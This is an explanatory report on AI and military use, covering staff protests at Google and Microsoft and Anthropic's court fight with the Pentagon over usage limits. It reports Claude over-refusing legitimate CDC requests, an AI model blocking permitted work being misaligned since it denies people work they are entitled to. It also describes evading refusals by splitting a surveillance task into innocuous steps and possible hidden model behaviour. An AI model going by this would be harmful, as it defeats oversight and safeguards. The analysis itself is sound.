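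The new model improves on its predecessor by 40 percentage points instead of 50, so the filtering removed only a fifth of the improvement. A result like this is plausible because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer would normally want to keep. Filtering may work better for biological weapons, where an attacker relies more on specialised facts that a model does not need for ordinary work. But a user who has the missing material can train the model on it.

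Open release lets universities and small companies study and adapt a powerful model without paying for access, and defenders can use it to look for flaws without asking a foreign company's permission. But because nobody can recall published weights, an open-weight developer needs to do more testing before release than a company that can still withdraw its model.

### The robot makers' pledge

Robots pose a similar problem, since makers lose physical control of them after selling them. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics published an open letter about general-purpose robots, such as the four-legged machines that inspect factories. The companies pledged not to weaponise these robots or the software that controls them, not to help others do so, and to review customers' plans for the robots when possible. They did not object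 to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

The pledge created no body to monitor the signatories and set no penalty for breaking it. Ghost Robotics, an American company whose robot dogs had already appeared with a rifle mounted on top, did not sign. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with an armed robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. Unitree said that it did not sell to the Chinese military. That could be true even if the robot was a Unitree, because an army can buy a commercial robot from a dealer and attach the gun itself.

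The pledge therefore covers what the signatories will sell more than how people will use their robots. Boulanin and colleagues report that Boston Dynamics has also developed ways to detect when one of its robot dogs is carrying or firing a weapon, or is near gunfire. A manufacturer that detects this can revoke the customer's licence or refuse software updates. Boston Dynamics has also supported a Massachusetts bill to restrict armed robots, which would apply to companies that never signed the pledge.

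### What small companies can afford

Large AI companies can employ biologists and chemists to test their models, but the small and medium-sized companies that make up most of Europe's AI industry rarely can. At a roundtable with Boulanin and colleagues, these smaller companies asked for a formal method suited to their size that they could use without a dedicated compliance team. It could include checklists, self-assessments and basic screening of customers.

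Safety work tends to cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. If two specialists cost $400,000 a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on them, while one with $5 million spends 8%. Smaller AI developers also have less contact with the officials who write the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that some were unhappy about the secrecy of the White House scheme.

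The safeguards a small company must provide depend partly on where it gets its model. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's online service benefits from OpenAI's filters and monitoring, but one that downloads an open-weight model or trains its own has to provide the safeguards itself. The company in the toxic molecule experiment had trained its own model. A single checklist question about what would happen if someone reversed the model's goal might have alerted the company to the danger before the Swiss laboratory's invitation did. Checking who the customers are and why they want a drug-design tool would also be manageable for a company with a few dozen customers, but it is impossible for one that offers a free download to anyone.

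## Staff protest and company pledges at Google and Microsoft

Safety frameworks mainly address misuse by outsiders and don't settle whether a company should sell its product to a military. At Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025, employees campaigned against work for particular military customers, and each company gave up some of that work.

### How Google staff opposed Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring commercial AI into military intelligence. Google, its main industry partner, supplied AI to analyse drone video. According to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), the news site Gizmodo revealed the company's role in March 2018.

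Employees feared that the software could help the military choose targets for drone strikes. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel Maven and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by 4 April. The online Software Ethics Casebook puts the eventual number at nearly 4,000.

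Diane Greene, who led Google's cloud business, defended the Maven contract at a company-wide meeting, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. About a dozen employees resigned in May. Academics published a letter supporting the staff. Casilli (2018), one of the first to sign it, writes in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* that in June Google issued AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military. Google also decided not to renew the contract.

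The staff got less than they had asked for. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and its principles allowed military work that did not involve weapons. KAIST had made a similarly limited promise that spring. Outsiders could not check whether either institution kept its word.

### Google's return to classified military work

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Maven protest made Google wary of defence projects in general. But in February 2025 the company revised its principles and removed the pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google had made the pledge on its own, so it didn't need anyone else's agreement to withdraw it.

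Google remained cautious about some military work after its pledge ended. In February 2026 it left a $100 million drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. But two months later it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The two sides signed the deal on 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Hundreds of employees had just asked Pichai to refuse. In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they warned that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes.

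| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Analysing drone video | General use of Gemini on classified networks |
| Staff signatures | Nearly 4,000 | Close to 600 at first, about 1,000 by early May |
| Competitors | Took over the work after Google left | OpenAI and xAI had already signed similar deals |
| Google's response | Let the contract end and ruled out AI weapons | Kept the contract and told staff it "proudly" works with the military |

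According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the new contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but states that Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Fortune that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google's 2018 pledge ruled out building certain technologies, whereas the 2026 contract only expresses a preference about how the Pentagon uses Google's technology.

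eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and must apparently help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Legal experts say US agencies can lawfully buy Americans' location records, purchase records and social media posts from brokers and analyse them with AI. If they are right, and Gemini refused to combine this data into profiles of thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could ask Google to remove the filter that caused the refusal.

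Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI considers Google's terms more permissive than OpenAI's, which seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's models for some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and other clauses could weaken that guarantee.

Google defended the agreement as part of a broad effort by AI and cloud companies to support national security. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that develops Gemini, told Fortune that current language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, since the terms would be hard to tighten once models became more capable. The researcher also said many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it.

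DeepMind's British staff then tried to organise. The Communication Workers Union held a vote among its members there, and 98% backed the bid for recognition, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* attributes the 98% to all of DeepMind's UK workers, but union members are more likely than other staff to support recognition. The union wants Google to end military use of its AI, restore the weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body.

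On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google said the unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. Recognition on those terms would give staff an organisation and a regular meeting with management, but no formal say over military contracts.

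### Microsoft and the Israeli army's recordings

Microsoft's case involved an existing customer, the Israeli military intelligence unit Unit 8200. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and Azure allowed it to keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank.

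+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and internal Microsoft documents leaked to The Guardian. The documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data, and Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians.

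In May, after earlier media reports, Microsoft (2025) had announced that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms of service. After the more specific August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

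Microsoft had acted without looking at any of the recordings. Its privacy commitments to customers kept it from opening their files, so the review used the company's own accounts, emails and other business records. These showed that the ministry was using AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands, but not what it had stored. Microsoft also cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government does on other companies' clouds.

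Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. The rule that stops Microsoft from reading a hospital's patient records also kept it from checking an intelligence agency's recordings. Before signing a contract, a supplier could negotiate a right to audit sensitive government projects, just as the company selling targeting software could ask for error reports. Without that right, the supplier may not learn of a breach until somebody leaks the evidence.

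The decision's effect on surveillance is doubtful. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press (AP) that it would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, though officials have reason to play down any damage. Microsoft would not tell the AP how it would stop the army from moving the work to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

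Microsoft is revising how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and it plans to reconsider its policies as projects and conflicts change. Employees can also report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the final report for leaving out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. A month earlier, the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious human rights abuses.

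Investors had less success. In July 2025, 60 shareholders holding $80 million of stock asked for a review of how Microsoft deals with customers who misuse its AI. That December, shareholders voted down a proposal to assess the company's human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

### How Microsoft treated the protesters

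A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid was campaigning against Microsoft's Israeli contracts by 2024. In October 2024, the company fired two members who had organised an unauthorised lunchtime vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*). It fired two more employees after a protester interrupted its fiftieth anniversary event in April 2025.

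In August 2025 protesters occupied Smith's office, and police arrested seven people, only two of them current employees. Microsoft fired those two and two others who had joined protest camps at its headquarters, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. The company cited safety concerns and serious breaches of its policies. One of the four had also sent a mass email that bypassed the company's restrictions on certain words related to Palestine (RTTNews' *Microsoft fires two more employees over protests against Israeli military contracts*).

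Microsoft dismissed at least eight people over these protests, four of them about a month before it cut off the Israeli unit. The company can punish an occupation and still agree with part of the protesters' complaint without contradicting itself. But the firings made protest riskier for other employees, and the anonymous reporting channel came only afterwards.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, credit the campaign with helping to force Microsoft's decision. This is plausible, since the protests kept attention on the contracts and Microsoft acknowledged employees' concerns when it announced its first review. But that review found nothing, and the company acted only after journalists produced evidence, from sources and leaked documents, that a rule had been broken.

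### What gives staff leverage

Employees can put pressure on a company because their skills are scarce, their protests attract publicity, and a bad reputation makes it harder to recruit. They have less leverage when the contract is worth more. If a hypothetical military contract earned a company $10 million a year in profit, and each engineer who resigned cost it $500,000 in recruitment and lost work, 20 resignations would wipe out the first year's profit. If the contract earned $200 million a year, it would take 400.

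These sources of leverage have weakened since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the Fortune reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have made it easier for employers to resist workers, and that managers think AI may even replace engineers. Technology workers were never well organised, because employers had usually treated them well. Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, so employees now have more trouble finding colleagues who share their concerns.

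Competitors' choices have further weakened staff leverage. By May 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar Pentagon terms, so a Google employee who resigned in protest had fewer large AI companies to move to. Google could also point to the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic, which had refused, as a sign of what might happen if it refused too.

Publicity can still put pressure on AI companies. OpenAI's Pentagon deal led to staff dissent, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal attracted less attention, perhaps because it came later.

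Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, both AI researchers in Montreal, recommend collective action, including strikes and whistleblowing. They acknowledge that international students may face more danger from direct action than local students. The same is probably true in companies, where an engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country if fired.

### What AI professionals think about defence work

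The protesters' views may not be typical. In a survey published in 2020, Georgetown's CSET asked 160 AI professionals about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Of these, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The biggest attraction was the chance to do cutting-edge research on complex problems. Even if the sample had been random, the 38% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

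The survey had no direct question about autonomous weapons. Its example of battlefield work was a contract for augmented-reality headsets for soldiers. Another survey from the same period, which covered lethal autonomous weapons, found that 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on them. They had fewer objections to other military uses, particularly logistics. Someone could therefore welcome a Pentagon grant for medical research and still sign a letter against Maven.

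Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers instead of researchers and concluded that commercial AI companies see the Pentagon as an attractive customer, despite the obstacles in its traditional contract rules and buying practices. Bowne serves in the US armed forces and wanted to learn how the Pentagon could attract such companies. The respondents also stood to gain from Pentagon contracts in a way that most engineers do not.

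There is no known direct successor to the Georgetown survey, and all three surveys predate the Pentagon deals of 2026. Signatures and union votes are a poor substitute for surveys because they count people who have already taken a side. A new survey would be most useful if it had separate questions on logistics, intelligence analysis, targeting and autonomous weapons, and compared the answers of staff and their managers.

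### Whether refusal just hands the work to others

Critics of refusing military work argue that doing so hands it to less careful suppliers, or leaves democracies weaker than their rivals. The second argument has some public support. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also argues that one private company should not set the rules for the US military.

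Google's departure from Maven supports the claim that other companies will do the work if one refuses. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir quickly took over the contract and that Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai joined the project. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web to recommend targets. The system has since supported strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Employees succeeded in getting Google to leave, but this did not stop the technology, as some of them had hoped it would.

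This history is weaker evidence that refusal leaves a democracy defenceless. The Pentagon got its system, and Google's departure did not visibly prevent it from fighting. The departure may have delayed the system or made the software worse for a while, but neither is established. The two criticisms are also in tension, because the more easily other companies can replace the one that refuses, the less its refusal weakens the armed forces.

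It is also unclear whether the new suppliers were less careful, because a company's willingness to leave a project is weak evidence of how careful it would have been if it had stayed. Google might have pressed for better testing, but the contract it accepted in 2026 gives it no veto and requires it to adjust its safeguards on request. Microsoft, one of the companies that joined Maven, later cut off a military customer for breaking its terms.

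Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia value refusal partly because it ends a person's own contribution to weapons, even if someone else takes over the work. They also credit the Maven campaign with slowing Google's return to military work. Google kept its weapons pledge for almost seven years, during which the Pentagon had one fewer large supplier to choose from. A company's refusal has the most effect when few others can do the work, but that is also when it could most harm a country that needs the technology to defend itself.

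## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use

Unlike Google, which left Project Maven, Anthropic wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon, but with two limits on how the military could use its technology. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides have been in court since March 2026.

### Anthropic as a military supplier

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out the facts neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after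 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed a good deal of military work, including analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

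Some researchers doubt how much these limits meant. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site obtained by suing the government. The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all mention refining models for uses that include "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the companies' stated limits. But the phrase is too broad to prove that the limits meant little, since it could also cover cargo drones.

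### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

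A supplier that signs such a clause accepts any use the law allows, now or later. If Congress legalised a new kind of domestic data collection next year, a company whose contract banned mass surveillance could still object to the Pentagon using its model for this, while one that had agreed to all lawful uses would already have consented. In practice, the customer's own lawyers also make the first judgement about what is lawful, and few outsiders can question that judgement on classified work.

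Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued about the clause by email from December to March. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the emails became public on 30 June 2026 through one of the lawsuits. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He was also concerned that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

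On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and from anyone affiliated with the department. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

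Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with it. Under that order, a company that made boots for the army and used Claude to answer customer emails would have had to give up either its army business or Claude.

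### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk

Congress created this power to exclude a supplier in 2010 because it worried that the globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. The department also relied on a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

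Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, become increasingly hostile in the press and questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

Anthropic answered the claim about disabling Claude with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. This is possible in principle. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version, but a test could miss behaviour a developer had deliberately hidden. But the same is true of every large language model, and the government conceded that Claude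 was technically no riskier than the others. Its case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

Michael's conduct makes the distrust harder to believe. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Most of the dates in the right-hand column come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

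| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | The law that began as a 2010 measure, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation and both orders of 27 February | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
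| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation and both orders were unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Appeals | The government appealed the March ruling, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied heavily on the fact that nobody in the government had recorded any supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. But they also said Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting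 the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Washington judges gave the military more latitude. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, they weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the insults and the supposed kill switch and asked about Claude's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision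 too (Foretek (2026), *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

Katsas wrote the September ruling, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they concluded the department had enough grounds to consider Claude's continued use a national security risk under the 2018 Act. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

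In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when the record of Congress's debates suggests legislators had other threats in mind. Such a record can inform a court but does not bind it. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

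### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 Act was still in force, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its systems and contractors could not use it on Pentagon work. But Lin ruled against the designation under the older law, Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, and the orders that most of the agencies she examined had used to drop Claude. The boot maker could therefore use Claude for its customers' emails, but not to perform its army contract.

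Press accounts seem to contradict each other because most describe only one of the two cases. On 8 September The Intercept reported that a federal judge had overturned Hegseth's ban. On 25 September Defense News published *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Each was accurate about the ruling it covered. The rulings do conflict on the Constitution, since Lin found that the government had violated it and the Washington court found that Hegseth had not. Accounts also differ on whether the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, it did so in March, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

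The full D.C. Circuit had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

It is also uncertain how well the Pentagon is managing without Claude. It had reportedly moved about 90% of its classified AI workload off Claude by September, but in late October Toh and Mullins thought it unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. Both accounts could be right if the remaining 10% includes the systems that are hardest to change.

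### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

All four companies had signed similar agreements in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. Besides supplying software, they agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, join its staff in simulated crises and forecast the dangers of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of what they sell is a conflict of interest.

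OpenAI reportedly completed its deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The amended contract lets the company place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations. It has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document.

| Company | Mass domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Evidence |
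|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Prohibited | Prohibited | Court record |
| OpenAI | Prohibited, according to the company | The model may not direct them, according to the company | Company statements and a partly redacted contract |
| Google | Technology "not intended for" it | Technology "not intended for" them without appropriate human oversight | Press reports of the classified contract |
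| xAI | Unknown | Unknown | 2025 contract papers with no oversight section |

The blank entry for xAI may mean little, because The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's and xAI's classified-network contracts.

OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement also rules out "high-stakes automated decisions". If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted at least as many limits from OpenAI as it had refused from Anthropic. The contract's wording may explain why. A clause that bans surveillance "in violation of the law" adds nothing to a promise of lawful use. Amodei suspected something similar and told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was speaking as a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the business. Alternatively, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public defence of them, which would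 be consistent with Lin's findings. The oversight section might settle the question if the government released it.

Two of the documents suggested that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. Both parties said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

DW reported that by 1 May the Pentagon had classified-network agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (xAI's owner) and the start-up Reflection. According to the Commercial Dispatch, one of the agreements, with a company it did not identify, called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. Michael said that relying on a single supplier would have been irresponsible.

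### How a usage limit works on a classified network

Suppose an analyst at a military intelligence agency gives Claude Gov phone location records bought from a data broker and asks it to list every American who attended three protests. Several things might stop this, but Anthropic controls few of them.

The contract would probably forbid the request as part of a programme of mass surveillance. To block it, though, someone in the agency has to know the rule, apply it, and decide whether one list of protesters amounts to "mass" surveillance.

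Claude might refuse, because Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful requests. But very broad refusals would obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the system. A model also has only the current request to go on, so it might not recognise the task's purpose if the analyst divided it into small steps and called the people "device owners".

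Monitoring is weaker on classified networks than on the commercial service, where Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests, and the scoring software cannot block anything. Lin described the limits on military use as purely contractual. Anthropic would therefore learn about the list of protesters only if the customer told it or somebody leaked it, which is how Microsoft found out about Unit 8200.

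The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude to help identify targets during the bombing of Iran, even after Hegseth's ban. When asked whether Anthropic's technology had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know. Such use would not necessarily have broken either of Anthropic's limits, because they allow software to suggest targets to people who make the final decision.

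Anthropic's lack of access weakens both sides' claims. The company could not switch off Claude during a battle, so the Pentagon had little reason to fear that it would. The public also had little reason to feel protected by the limits, because Anthropic could not check whether the military followed them. If the military had breached them, Anthropic could have complained, refused to renew the contract or gone to court, but only after discovering the breach.

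A contractual limit still has some use because it gives a military lawyer a reason to object to an order and a potential whistleblower a clear rule to point to. To verify compliance, a supplier could ask for an auditor with security clearance, perhaps from the Pentagon's inspector general, to read a sample of requests and report only whether any broke the contract. If one request in 1,000 broke it, a random sample of 500 would have a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. The auditor could improve these odds by starting with the requests that have the highest risk scores.

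OpenAI's engineers inside the military might also notice misuse, but their job is to help the military use the product. The Pentagon's own checks may be no better. A March 2026 Brennan Center report questioned whether the department could get enough data from suppliers to monitor proprietary systems properly. It also found that the department had sharply cut back its testing of major weapons systems.

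### Who should decide what the military may do with AI

Michael objects to letting one company set the military's rules mainly on democratic grounds. Voters elect a president who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress can question both, but nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. The argument is stronger because the military depends on a few suppliers. Anthropic's models were the first on classified networks, so its terms affected what the armed forces could do in a way that a minor supplier's would not.

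Another objection is that company limits are impractical. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer who sees a drone swarm approaching a ship can't wait for a company's approval. If each of seven suppliers had its own limits, officers would also need to remember which model they could use for which task. Both problems would be smaller if the Pentagon and its suppliers agreed on exceptions in advance, such as for defence against incoming missiles and drones.

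Anthropic did not claim the right to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic's position was closer to that of a manufacturer that sells a product but will not certify it for certain uses. Its lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Hegseth had made much the same point in February when he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would hold a veto over it, which, if true, meant that Anthropic did not hold one either.

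The reliability argument concerns the current state of the technology. A model that correctly decided whether an approaching vehicle was hostile 99% of the time would make 20 mistakes over 2,000 vehicles, and some of those mistakes would be fatal. If soldiers checked each decision and caught three-quarters of the mistakes, five would remain. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, so its judgement on reliability deserves weight, but the Pentagon could test Claude's reliability itself. The argument weakens as models improve, so it does not support a permanent ban.

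The surveillance argument concerns a gap in the law. Until recently, US agencies needed many analysts to make much use of the personal data they buy from brokers, but a language model could cheaply profile everyone in that data. Limiting a model to "all lawful uses" offers no protection if the law was written when such profiling was impractical. A company is not accountable to the public for how it fills that gap, but the gap can still cause harm while legislators are slow to act.

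Many people on both sides would prefer Congress to decide. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, and companies that insist on the same rule would no longer lose business to less cautious competitors. The House of Representatives tried to deal with part of the problem in April 2024, when it passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The bill would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2023 the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it can rewrite that directive more easily than Congress can change a law.

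Toh and Mullins argue that legal authority is not enough if the government lacks the knowledge to use it. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop, maintain and oversee military AI, especially the data systems that models depend on, and to accept the initial cost. The Brennan Center's report supports their concern. It found that Congress often cannot see how the military uses AI, and legislators are unlikely to regulate practices they do not know about.

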